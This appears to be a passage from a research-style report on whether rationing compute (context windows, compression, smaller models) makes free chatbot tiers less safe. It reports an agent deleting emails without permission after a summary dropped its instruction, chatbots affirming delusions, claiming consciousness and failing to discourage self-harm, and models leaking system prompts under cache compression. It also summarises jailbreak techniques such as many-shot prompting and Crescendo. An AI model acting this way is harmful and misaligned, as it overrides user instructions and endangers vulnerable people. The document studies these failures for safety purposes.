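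Howard and colleagues propose a method that needs much less compute. Their system generates the first few tokens of an answer at temperature 0 and checks whether they look like the start of a refusal. If they do, the user gets the refusal. If not, the system discards them and samples an answer as usual. At a temperature of 2, this method increased the share of original refusals that were repeated from 91.9 to 98.3 per cent and added only 2 to 4 per cent to the typical response time. Generating a full answer at temperature 0 first worked equally well but took almost twice as long.

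This check makes it harder to get past a refusal by asking the same question again, but it can't stop a jailbreak that works at temperature 0. A provider would save very little by withholding the check from free users.

### Free and paid settings

None of these studies compared free and paid plans, and OpenAI doesn't publish its sampling settings, so there is no evidence on whether those settings differ by tier.

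A provider saves no money by using a different temperature for free users, because drawing a token takes the same computation at any temperature. The settings could still differ by accident when the tiers run different models, because developers often recommend settings for each model separately. For instance, Howard and colleagues used the recommended top-p values of 0.8 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.95 for Qwen3.8-27B.

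Providers have a financial reason to limit the number of samples, but free users would lose the protection of extra samples only if subscribers had it, and it is unknown whether they do.

An outsider could compare the plans by sending the same harmful requests to both many times and counting the failures. If the true failure rates were 0.2 and 0.01 per cent, 100 attempts on each plan would usually produce no failures, so a useful comparison would need thousands.

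## Context limits and long conversations

A conversation can become less safe just by getting long, even if nobody is attacking the model. For quick replies, free ChatGPT users have a context window half the size of the one Plus subscribers get, so they fill it sooner.

A language model doesn't retain a conversation between replies. Each time the user sends a message, the software around the model gives it the earlier messages along with the new one. Once the messages no longer fit in the model's context window, the software has to leave something out.

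### What happens to the oldest messages

A provider has four main options.

- Cutting: the software deletes the oldest messages and keeps the most recent ones.
- Summarising: a model writes a short account of the conversation, which replaces the original. Engineers call this compaction.
- Retrieval: the software stores old messages and brings back any that seem relevant to the new question.
- Stopping: the chat ends, and the user has to start another.

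Whichever option the provider chooses, the software can still send the full system prompt every time. A developer's rule may therefore remain in the context after a user's early message is gone.

ChatGPT uses the last option, starting a new chat, for free users. According to OpenAI, the new chat sometimes starts with a summary of the old one, though the summary may leave out an earlier instruction. ChatGPT may also offer an upgrade that lets the user continue in the same chat.

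Summaries of long conversations can lose many of the user's instructions. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" at the start of histories about 100,000 tokens long. Keeping only the last five turns lost nearly all of these instructions. Across all the methods they tested, an average of 17 per cent survived.

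Ordinary chat histories gave the worst results, but each one combined about 128 separate conversations, so a real conversation about one subject might fare better. Retention also depended on length, and in one set of histories it reached about 90 per cent when the text was only 10,000 tokens long. A small context window could therefore produce more faithful summaries, but the software would have to summarise more often.

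Repeated summarising can also lose more of the original instructions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave AI agents a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one of the rules, and the tenth left out about two. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a lost rule rarely came back. Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

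The researchers also examined 269 instructions from real programming sessions. Summaries lost 6 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 37 per cent of those about what to leave alone. A likely reason is that a model can continue a task when the summary omits what it mustn't do. Safety rules are often prohibitions, so summaries may be especially likely to drop them.

Losing a rule doesn't always lead to harm. In the programming task, agents started cheating before the first summary, so the missing rules can't explain why they began. Wang and colleagues found a clearer effect when they asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it never deleted an email before summarising, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30.

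### A constructed example

Suppose a free user and a Plus subscriber have the same conversation with the same model, each with the context window ChatGPT gives their tier for quick replies. About 1,000 tokens in, the user mentions having suicidal thoughts, and the model responds with concern and a crisis line number. They go on to discuss work, sleep and an argument with a sister. At 40,000 tokens, the user asks for help with a short letter giving the sister a guitar and a cat.

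This request is ordinary on its own, but after the earlier message it could be a sign that the user is preparing to die. A safe model would ask about that before helping with the letter. Whether it can depends on the size of the context window and on what the provider carries forward from earlier messages.

| What the software does | 27,000-token window | 54,000-token window |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts the oldest messages | The disclosure is gone | The model can still see it |
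| Summarises | It survives only if the summary mentions it | The model can still see it |
| Retrieves relevant messages | The search may miss it, because the letter seems unrelated | The model can still see it |
| Stops the chat | It is gone unless something carries it into the new chat | The model can still see it |
| Keeps a separate safety note | The note mentions it | The model can see it and the note |

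The larger window only postpones the problem, because by 60,000 tokens, cutting the oldest messages would have removed the disclosure from both. A separate note would work with either window and take up very little space.

Wang and colleagues tested a similar idea for instructions. A small model read only the user's messages and kept a list of lasting instructions, which the software added to the summary. This method preserved more than 90 per cent of the instructions. The researchers didn't test disclosures of distress, which can be harder to recognise than an explicit instruction.

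In 2026, OpenAI introduced notes of this kind for ChatGPT, called "safety summaries" (*Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*). A specially trained model writes short, factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and can use in later chats. In OpenAI's tests of risk spread across several conversations, safe responses by GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52 per cent in cases of possible harm to others.

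OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so the remaining risk is unclear. A 50 per cent improvement, for example, could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. GPT-5.5 Instant was the default at the time for both free users and subscribers, and the announcement mentions no difference between plans. If the notes work equally well with Luna, they should remove much of the disadvantage of a small context window in cases like the constructed one.

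Even a very brief note may help. In *AI Psychosis* (2026), a study of delusional language in chatbot conversations, giving the model a score for the user's current state substantially weakened the tendency of such language to build up.

### How long contexts weaken safe behaviour

Keeping the whole conversation in context doesn't necessarily make a model behave more safely. Models adapt to patterns in the text they receive, a process called in-context learning. This lets them match a user's preferred style, but it can also override their safety training.

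In 2024, Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker exploits this by filling the context with examples of the forbidden behaviour. Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026) explain in *“AI Psychosis” in Context* that the model's likelihood of reproducing the behaviour rises predictably with the number of examples.

A small window limits this attack. At 100 tokens per example, a 27,000-token window holds at most 270 examples, while the 1,050,000-token window available to paying developers holds 10,500. The free tier is harder to attack in this respect, which protects other people more than the user.

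Long conversations can also cause problems without an attacker. Nicholls and colleagues cite 2025 work by Laban and colleagues indicating that a model's performance in short exchanges may not carry over to longer ones. *Slipstream* (2026) reports that accuracy falls as the context grows, even when all the relevant information is still there, with published estimates of the drop ranging from 13.9 to 85 per cent. A rule can therefore lose influence while it is still in the context window. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this weakening from what happens when a summary deletes rules, which needs a different remedy.

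In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) measured how conversation length affects safety, using real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They gave GPT-5.4 up to 20 messages at a time and asked it to reply to each of the user's messages. They then repeated the test with more of the earlier conversation included.

When users expressed suicidal thoughts, GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm 30.0 per cent of the time, rising to 41.1 per cent with 350 extra messages. Delusional replies also became more common. Part of the effect remained after adjusting for how often the chatbot had already behaved the same way. With that adjustment, each additional 100 messages increased delusional behaviour by about 4 percentage points and reduced attempts to discourage harm by about 4 points.

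These results suggest that cutting old messages can protect a vulnerable user. But the researchers selected conversations that went badly, and most of the chatbot's earlier replies came from the older GPT-4o. The self-harm conversations came from only six people. The researchers also chose cases in which the user had expressed suicidal intent, so the results don't show what happens when the only warning is in the messages that were cut.

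### Five models in the same delusional conversation

Nicholls and colleagues found that a long conversation history makes some models less safe and others safer. In September 2025, one of the researchers talked to GPT-5 Instant in ChatGPT while playing Lee, a depressed and withdrawn user who gradually becomes convinced that reality is a computer simulation. Over 116 turns, the chatbot took the name Anima, claimed it was becoming conscious and helped Lee collect evidence for the simulation.

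The researchers then gave this history to five other models as if those models had written the chatbot's replies. They tested each model with no history, after the first 50 turns and after all 116, using the same 12 prompts each time. These included plans to stop psychiatric medication and cut off family. Another four prompts made sense only after the full conversation.

Human raters scored the answers from 0 to 3 on four risky behaviours, such as accepting a delusion as true, and four protective ones, such as suggesting outside help. The table shows each model's average scores and how they changed.

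| Model | Average risk | Average safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Risk was already 1.65 at the first message, with no significant change |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 after 116 turns |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 1.50 after 50 turns and 2.12 after 116; safety fell from 0.71 to 0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
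| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns, then levelled off; risk fell from 0.33 to 0.04 |

GPT-4o denied being conscious at the first message, but after 116 turns it described itself as an emergent mind that the conversation had created. Gemini sometimes tried to prevent harm without questioning the delusion. For example, it urged Lee to keep taking his medication so he could go on recording glitches in the simulation.

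GPT-5.2 Instant used the same history as evidence that Lee was unwell. Without any history, it treated his claim to be an administrator of the simulation as a metaphor and offered to help turn it into a creative project. After the full conversation, it reminded him that he had called the chatbot the only thing he was certain of, and warned that he was relying on it too much. It couldn't have given that warning if the earlier message had dropped out of its context window.

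A smaller context window could therefore make GPT-4o safer for its users but GPT-5.2 Instant less safe. The effect on GPT-5.2 Instant was more relevant to free users when the tests were run in December 2025, because it was their default model in ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 answered without reasoning, while Grok and Gemini used reasoning, so a larger reasoning budget didn't guarantee safer behaviour.

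The whole conversation was about 30,000 tokens long, slightly more than a free ChatGPT window now holds. But the safer models' responses were already much more protective after 50 turns, which would fit easily. In this case, the conversation would have contained enough evidence for a model to recognise the danger well before it filled a free user's window.

The study can't separate the effect of conversation length from that of content, because the later turns were also more extreme. The raters knew how much history the model had seen, and nearly all prompts were run only once. The researchers also tested the models through developer access, which may lack some of the consumer products' safeguards.

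*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026) criticises the study for including only five models, adapting its script to the chatbot's replies and leaving out delusions about AI itself. The last criticism seems overstated, since Lee came to believe he and the chatbot had a special role in the simulation. The small number of models is a limitation, but the differences between them were large.

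### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. It said ChatGPT might suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that broke its rules. The statement comes from OpenAI's post *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published after a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used ChatGPT, and is quoted in *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*.

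On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model after working with more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 per cent. The figure covers sensitive conversations in general, so it doesn't show how much the update helped in long ones.

For its May 2026 changes, OpenAI trained ChatGPT to notice when earlier messages changed the meaning of a later request, as in the constructed example. In tests of long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 per cent in cases of possible harm to others. This training can only help if the warning is still in the context window or in a note, so losing early messages now matters more.

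### Compressing the model's working memory

A provider can also save money on long conversations without shortening the window. For every token, the model calculates a key, which helps determine how relevant the token is, and a value, which holds the information the model takes from it. To generate the next token, the model compares a query with all the keys and combines the values accordingly:

Attention(*Q*, *K*, *V*) = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*) *V*

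*Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values, and *d* is the length of each key. Softmax turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, so the most relevant tokens contribute most.

The software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so it doesn't have to recalculate them for each new token. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the conversation and takes up a lot of memory. Providers can shrink it by storing the numbers less precisely or by deleting entries that seem unimportant (eviction). The user can still see the full conversation, but the model can no longer use the deleted entries.

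In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression* (2025), Chen, Geh and colleagues tested five eviction methods on two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. They wrote system prompts that began with an order to keep the instructions secret, followed by an ordinary task instruction. They then compressed the system prompt and asked the model to reveal it.

With several compression methods, the models still followed the task instruction well but increasingly revealed their system prompts. These methods had kept more of the entries for the task than for the instruction to keep the prompt secret. At very high compression, leaks became less common again because too little of the prompt remained for the models to repeat.

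When the task instruction came first, the models became much worse at following it. Deleting entries more evenly across the instructions, or protecting certain important words, reduced the leaks with little loss in performance. A provider could therefore save memory with less risk, but testing the model on ordinary tasks might not reveal that a safety rule had been lost.

The experiment covered small, older models and leaked prompts, so it doesn't show that compression leads to harmful answers. It also provides no evidence that ChatGPT or any other major chatbot compresses the cache more heavily for free users. If one did, its free and paid plans could advertise the same context window while their models used different amounts of the conversation.

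### When a smaller window is less safe

A smaller context window makes a free user less safe only when several conditions are all met. The conversation must be too long for the free window but short enough for the paid one. The missing part must contain something that should make the answer more cautious, and no summary, note or reminder from the user has kept that information in the window. The model must also have been likely to answer more cautiously if it had seen the information.

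Many conversations never get long enough to exceed the context window. In those that do, a smaller window may be safer if the dropped messages would have drawn the model into a delusion or helped an attacker. A smaller window is riskiest for someone who reveals a danger once and never mentions it again, especially if the model is otherwise good at recognising distress.

No study seems to have varied only the size of the context window in a commercial chatbot. Moore and colleagues came closest by changing how many earlier messages the model received, but they didn't test summaries or memory systems. A study in *JAMA Psychiatry* compared free and paid versions of ChatGPT but used single prompts, so it couldn't detect an effect of window size. A direct test would give the same model the same long conversations, with a warning near the start, and change only the size of the window. Repeating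 it with safety notes turned on and off would show how much of the difference they remove.

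## Smaller and compressed models

A provider can cut costs by limiting a model's reasoning or context window, but it usually saves more by serving a different model. GPT-6 Luna costs developers a twentieth as much per token as GPT-6 Sol, and the saving applies to every question, however short. By comparison, storing a model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory it needs to about a quarter. Franzen describes Luna as OpenAI's option for high-volume, well-defined jobs, such as summarising text and answering simple questions. Free ChatGPT users also ask a Luna model about their medical and personal problems.

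### Three routes to a cheap model

A developer can train a small model from scratch, distil one from a larger model, or compress an existing model. OpenAI calls GPT-5.6 Luna its fastest and most cost-efficient model, a description that could apply to a model made by any of these methods.

A small model trained from scratch needs its own safety training. The developer can reuse data and methods from its larger models, but the small model doesn't inherit their behaviour automatically.

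In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model (the student) to reproduce answers generated by a larger one (the teacher). The student learns only what those answers demonstrate. If they are all solutions to mathematics problems, the student sees no examples of refusal, and the extra training may weaken whatever safety it had before.

This seems to have happened with some small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2025) gave them openly harmful questions. Nearly all of their reasoning began with a remark about needing to figure out the question, as if it were a homework problem. The 1.5-billion-parameter model complied with 27 per cent of the questions and the 7-billion-parameter model with 51 per cent.

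Two other 1.5-billion-parameter models were distilled from the same family of teachers, but their training data included reasoning about safety. Across 12 kinds of attack, attacks on these models succeeded an average of 7 and 2 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for the ordinary distilled model. These averages cover only harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Still, they show that distillation can pass on safe behaviour if the developer includes it in the training examples.

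Compression starts with a model that has already had its safety training. Quantization rounds the model's parameters, while pruning removes those that seem to matter least. According to *Beyond Perplexity* (2024), compression methods focus largely on preserving perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A compressed model can score well on perplexity and still lose some of its ability to refuse harmful requests.

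### How rounding can change a refusal

With 4 bits per weight, each weight in a group can take only 16 values. If those values run from −0.8 to 0.7 in steps of 0.1, a weight of 0.44 becomes 0.4, and one of −0.26 becomes −0.3. With 8 bits, the same range has 256 values in steps of about 0.006, so the rounding errors are much smaller.

A hypothetical tiny model has three weights and refuses a request when its score is above zero. To get the score, it multiplies each weight by a number representing one feature of the request, then adds the results. Those numbers are 1, 1 and 1 for a borderline request, and 2, 1 and 1 for a clearly harmful one.

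| | Original | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weight | 0.44 | 0.441 | 0.4 |
| Second weight | −0.26 | −0.259 | −0.3 |
| Third weight | −0.16 | −0.159 | −0.2 |
| Score for the borderline request | 0.02 (refuses) | 0.023 (refuses) | −0.1 (complies) |
| Score for the clearly harmful request | 0.46 (refuses) | 0.464 (refuses) | 0.3 (refuses) |

Rounding to 4 bits reverses the decision on the borderline request but not on the clearly harmful one. A real model's average accuracy may hardly change, because many of the rounding errors across its billions of weights cancel out and most of its answers aren't close to a boundary. Refusals are easier to disrupt because they depend heavily on the first few tokens of the reply.

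Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared quantized copies of three open models, each with 3 to 4 billion parameters, with the originals. To bring the models close to the boundary between refusing and complying, Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply to each harmful request and let the model continue. The 8-bit copies differed from the originals in whether they complied on 3 to 10 per cent of requests, but the changes towards compliance and towards refusal almost cancelled out. Running the original models again produced identical text, so the changes came from quantization.

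The 4-bit copies showed larger changes, which differed by model. Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content 24.2 per cent of the time, up from 18.0 per cent. Kaya's own labelling of a sample suggested a larger increase of 19 percentage points, with a wide margin of error. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 34.8 per cent of jailbreak prompts that had no supplied opening, down from 45.0 per cent. It also refused more harmless requests that were worded like jailbreaks, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. The third model, Qwen3-4B, showed no significant change in either test.

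Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have had the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors among the weights, or replacing them with random noise, had an average effect close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors tended to push behaviour the other way. The result therefore depended on exactly how the software had rounded the weights, which can't be worked out from the number of bits. A standard quality check might also miss such a change. When Kaya applied only half of each rounding error to Llama, the model's ability to predict text barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts fell by 5.8 percentage points.

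### Mild and severe compression

In an early study, *Decoding Compressed Trust*, Hong, Duan and colleagues (2024) applied five compression techniques to three leading models of the time and tested eight aspects of trustworthiness, including ethics and fairness. A 4-bit model remained about as trustworthy as the original, and moderate quantization even improved some scores. Quantizing to 3 bits or pruning half of the weights tended to reduce trustworthiness significantly.

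Later studies of 4-bit models found more problems. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 2 7B with AWQ, a popular quantization method. At a temperature of 0.95, the attack success rate rose from 29.8 per cent for the original model to 35.5 per cent at 8 bits and 37.1 per cent at 4 bits. The paper also reports a 4-bit rate of 42.4 per cent, but with a different sampling setting, so it can't be compared directly with the 29.8 per cent.

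Some quantization methods train the model further to make up for the rounding, which adds another risk because the training data can make the model less safe. A 4-bit Llama 2 made by one such method had an attack success rate of 18.5 per cent when the training data was harmless, and 77.4 per cent when it consisted of harmful requests and answers.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and storage format, using models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In the formats used by llama.cpp, a program for running open models, refusal rates changed by no more than 2.6 percentage points at 8 bits and 2.7 points at 4 bits. But 7 of the 11 models compressed to 4 bits with AWQ or GPTQ refused harmful requests less often, by 12 to 68 points, while their ordinary answers stayed about as good. Llama 3.2 1B had the largest drop in refusals,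 even though its score for answer quality rose.

A provider can also round the numbers in the key-value cache. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on nine models and found no bit width that was safe for all of them. DeepSeek-7B kept all its refusals at 8 bits, lost 5.9 per cent of them at 4 bits and lost most of them at 3. These results seem to be based on only 17 refusals, so the loss at 4 bits would be a single refusal.

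| Test | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: attack success rate, Llama 2 7B with AWQ | 10.5% | 17.4% | 29.5% | 38.6% |
| Kadadekar: largest change in refusal rate, llama.cpp formats | 2.6 points | 2.7 points | 8.2 points | 16.4 points |
| *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*: refusals lost, DeepSeek-7B | 0% | 5.9% | 64.7% | 76.5% |

The rows measure different things, but in all of them the damage is much greater at 2 or 3 bits than at 8. Storing weights in 8 bits usually has little effect on refusals, although the results from Chen and colleagues are an exception. At 4 bits, the damage depends so much on the method and the model that the number of bits is a poor predictor of it.

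Tests of nominally the same compressed model can disagree. Kadadekar found that 4-bit compression with AWQ lowered Llama 3.2 3B's refusal rate by almost 23 percentage points, whereas Kaya found no significant change in how often the compressed model complied with jailbreaks. The two studies used different prompts and different software to compress the model. Wang and colleagues found that AWQ made the Qwen2.5 models somewhat harder to jailbreak. A provider therefore has to test the exact version it serves.

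If the test finds a problem, fixing it may take little computing time. Chen and colleagues had the original and compressed models answer the same prompts, then trained the compressed one to give answers more like the original's. They changed only the weights that seemed most important for safety. This reduced the attack success rate for a 4-bit Llama 2 to 1.8 per cent and took 1.2 hours of computing time on graphics chips.

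It isn't known whether any major chatbot uses lower precision for free users. The research project Failure-First suggests lower precision as one possible reason for differences between free and paid access to the same open models. But those differences went in both directions, and the project couldn't identify their cause.

### Model size and jailbreaks

Wang and colleagues tested 59 open models with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, using 70 harmful questions. Model size had almost no relationship with the average success rate across all 12 kinds of attack. The rank correlation was +0.11, where 0 means no relationship and +1 means larger models were always easier to jailbreak.

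This average combines two opposite trends. More capable models were better at refusing openly harmful questions but more vulnerable to attacks that required them to follow a complicated scenario or a long conversation. One attack that hides the request in an elaborate story succeeded 34 per cent of the time against the version of SmolLM2 with 360 million parameters and 61 per cent against the version with 1.7 billion. *Turning Logic Against Itself* (2025) found the same tendency in much larger models. Its attack, which exploits a model's reasoning, worked better on the larger versions within several families, including Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

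In some model families, larger models are clearly safer, at least against simple requests. StableLM 2 complied with 76 per cent of openly harmful questions at 1.6 billion parameters but only 19 per cent at 12 billion. But in the Qwen3 family, attacks succeeded about 41 per cent of the time on average against both the 4-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions.

Models of the same size can differ greatly in safety depending on how they were trained. MiniCPM-2B complied with 19 per cent of openly harmful questions after its developer trained it on example answers. Another version, which also had preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, complied with 46 per cent. Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data rewarded helpfulness but included too few refusals.

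*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found large differences between models of similar size. Attacks succeeded 62.0 per cent of the time against Mistral 7B and 18.4 per cent against Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller Llama 3.2 3B fell between them at 30.8 per cent. Larger models tended to be more resistant, but the study covered only seven models, so the trend could easily be due to chance.

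Further training can also make very small models much more resistant to jailbreaks. Wang and colleagues trained three of the weaker ones, the smallest with 500 million parameters, against one jailbreak. This cut the average success rate across all 12 attacks from 58 to 10 per cent, but it barely helped against Crescendo, which starts with harmless messages and gradually works towards a forbidden request.

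These studies suggest that small models probably don't have to be easy to jailbreak. They don't show that small and large commercial models are equally resistant, because nearly all the models tested were open and some had received little safety training. The published scores for Luna and Sol are more relevant to ChatGPT users.

### When harmful help is useless

Attack success rates include forbidden answers that would not help an attacker. Wang and colleagues found that many of the weaker models repeated themselves when they complied. One version of TinyLlama, when asked how to injure someone, kept repeating generic phrases about using a sharp object.

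A higher compliance rate therefore needn't mean more harm. Suppose a small model complies with 40 per cent of attacks but gives usable instructions in a tenth of those cases, while a large model complies with 20 per cent and gives usable instructions in half. The small model gives usable instructions in 4 per cent of all attacks, and the large one in 10 per cent.

A model can also seem safe because it isn't capable enough to follow an attack. Crescendo succeeded less than 10 per cent of the time against the MobiLlama models, one of which complied with 64 per cent of openly harmful questions. Wang and colleagues found that models like these often gave irrelevant answers because they lost track of what the attacker wanted. If a developer made such a model more capable without improving its safety training, it would probably become easier to jailbreak.

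This offers little reassurance about GPT-5.6 Luna, which is far more capable than TinyLlama. OpenAI treats both Luna and Sol as having High capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. Even a weak model can also do serious harm in one sentence by encouraging a suicidal user or inventing a safe dose of a medicine.

### Why small models know fewer facts

Without search, a model can draw only on the conversation and the information stored in its parameters. Meta trained Llama 3.2 3B on 9 trillion tokens, or about 3,000 per parameter. Since each parameter is a single number, the model can't retain most of the details in that text.

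Training tends to preserve what most often helps the model predict text, such as grammar and widely repeated facts. A rule of grammar can help with millions of sentences, but the side effects of a rarely prescribed medicine have to be stored separately and help with only a few. A smaller model has less room for such facts, so its knowledge of rare topics is likely to suffer first.

This may partly explain why GPT-5 mini correctly answered only about half as many difficult factual questions as GPT-5 in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, although the two models may also differ in training.

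A model with less knowledge doesn't have to make more false statements, because it can decline to answer, as OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini often did. But a small model that follows its rules perfectly can still be less useful to someone with an uncommon illness, because it will more often have to answer that it lacks the information.

### Declining and noticing

A developer can train a small model to decline harmful requests and questions it can't answer. Examples include the safer distilled models and gpt-5-thinking-mini. It is harder to preserve safety that depends on knowing a fact or noticing that something is wrong.

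Suppose a free user asks how to take a new antidepressant and mentions that they also use a herbal remedy. The model may have learned what each one does but not that they are dangerous together. It then has no signal that anything is missing, so training it to express uncertainty won't help, and nothing in the question calls for a refusal. The model gives ordinary instructions for the antidepressant without warning about the interaction.

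Smaller models are plausibly also worse at noticing signs of distress, though this idea rests more on reasoning about their capabilities than on direct experiments. OpenAI's tests for its GPT-6 Astra system card included conversations about self-harm and violence in which the danger is typically not clear from any single message, so the model has to combine several ambiguous remarks. Astra did significantly better on these tests, but it is both a large model and a newer one with improved safety training, so the result doesn't show how much size contributed.

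The ability to refuse harmful requests also overlaps with the ability to notice them, because a model can't refuse a disguised request unless it recognises what the request is for. This may be why training against one jailbreak did little to stop Crescendo, a multi-turn jailbreak in which each message can look harmless.

Safety reminders in the prompt help only if the model has learned to act on them. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, adding one cut the success rate of attacks on Mistral 7B from 50 to 10 per cent, though the test used only 20 prompts. The same kind of reminder helped the small models tested by Wang and colleagues much less, and it gave almost no protection to those with the weakest safety training.

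A provider can make up for some of what a small model misses. With ChatGPT's safety notes, for example, the model that answers doesn't have to spot every warning sign itself. Web search could also reveal the interaction between the antidepressant and the herbal remedy, if the model or the system around it runs a search the user didn't ask for.

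## Direct comparisons of free and paid versions

Most experiments on rationing compute change one thing about a model at a time, and many use open models. A free plan can differ from a paid one in several ways, including its filters and the provider's standing instructions to the model. Researchers can measure the combined effect by giving both plans the same prompts, but they may not be able to tell what caused a difference.

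### Responses to signs of psychosis

In August 2025, Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis, a loss of touch with reality. They published the study, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026.

The researchers wrote 79 statements that someone with psychosis might type. They used the symptom categories of a standard clinical interview: delusions, paranoia, grandiosity, hallucinations and disorganised communication. For each statement, they wrote a control prompt of similar length and structure but with no psychotic content.

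On 28 and 29 August, the researchers entered each of the 158 prompts once into three versions of ChatGPT, in a new session each time. The versions were GPT-5 Auto, which was then the default for subscribers; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and "Free", which anyone could use without an account. Two clinicians rated each of the 474 responses as completely appropriate (0), somewhat appropriate (1) or completely inappropriate (2), without knowing which version had produced it. When the clinicians disagreed, the researchers rounded the average down, which favoured the chatbot.

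All three versions did much worse with psychotic prompts than with control prompts. The main result for the free version was an odds ratio of about 26, which is easy to misread.

The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20 per cent chance gives odds of 0.25. The researchers got the ratio of 26 by comparing the odds of a worse rating after a psychotic prompt with the odds after a control prompt, both in the free version, so it isn't a comparison of free users with subscribers.

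Dolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*, explains this correctly, but the headline leaves out the control prompts, so someone who reads only the headline could easily conclude that free users are 26 times worse off than paying ones.

An odds ratio of 26 doesn't mean "26 times as likely" either. Suppose the free version gave poor answers to 5 per cent of control prompts. Twenty-six times that would be 130 per cent, which is impossible. The correct calculation is:

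- Odds for control prompts: 0.05 ÷ 0.95 = 0.053
- Odds for psychotic prompts: 0.053 × 25.84 = 1.36
- Probability for psychotic prompts: 1.36 ÷ 2.36 = 58 per cent

In this hypothetical case, poor answers would be between eleven and twelve times as common after psychotic prompts.

Some reports, including Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), give a figure of 43 instead. Both figures come from the study. Its main analysis covers the three versions together, while a secondary analysis treats each version separately. The table shows the odds ratios from both analyses, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

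| Version | Main analysis | Secondary analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 25.84 (12.45 to 53.66) | 43.37 (18.44 to 112.80) |
| GPT-4o | No figure found | 14.15 (6.12 to 37.23) |
| GPT-5 Auto | 8.53 (3.05 to 23.84) | 9.08 (4.24 to 21.02) |

The main analysis is more useful here because it directly tests the difference between the free and paid versions. The odds ratio for GPT-5 Auto was 0.33 times that for the free version (confidence interval 0.16 to 0.68). If the two versions responded to psychotic content in the same way, a difference this large would occur by chance in about one study in 200 (p = 0.005).

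The confidence intervals for the three versions overlap, as JAMA Network noted in a 2026 press release about the study. This doesn't invalidate the result for GPT-5 Auto, because two intervals can overlap even when a direct test finds a clear difference.

A more serious weakness is that the test measures how much worse each version did with psychotic prompts than with control prompts, so a version could get a better result by answering the control prompts badly. Counting only the poor answers to psychotic prompts would avoid this problem, and the study's public dataset contains every rating needed. The abstract gives only odds ratios. If both versions had answered 5 per cent of control prompts poorly, the ratios would imply poor answers to about 58 per cent of psychotic prompts on the free version and 31 per cent on GPT-5 Auto, which is a serious difference but less than twofold.

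Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told Dolan that the only meaningful difference was between the free version and paid GPT-5. Subscribers who chose GPT-4o therefore had no demonstrable advantage over free users.

The study can't show that less compute caused the difference, because the researchers could see only the free version's answers. That version may have used a smaller model, less reasoning or different standing instructions, while GPT-5 Auto could switch to reasoning when a question seemed to need it. People with a free account also started on GPT-5 at the time, so the result may not apply to them. Five weeks later, OpenAI updated the default model to improve its responses to people in distress, so the figures are out of date.

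Jutla thinks that single prompts may underestimate the problem, because many reported cases of psychosis involved very long conversations. It is unknown whether the difference between the versions would grow or shrink in longer conversations. If the difference persisted, it could affect people who are already disadvantaged. JAMA Network noted that people at risk of psychosis may be overrepresented among the poor, who are presumably less likely to subscribe.

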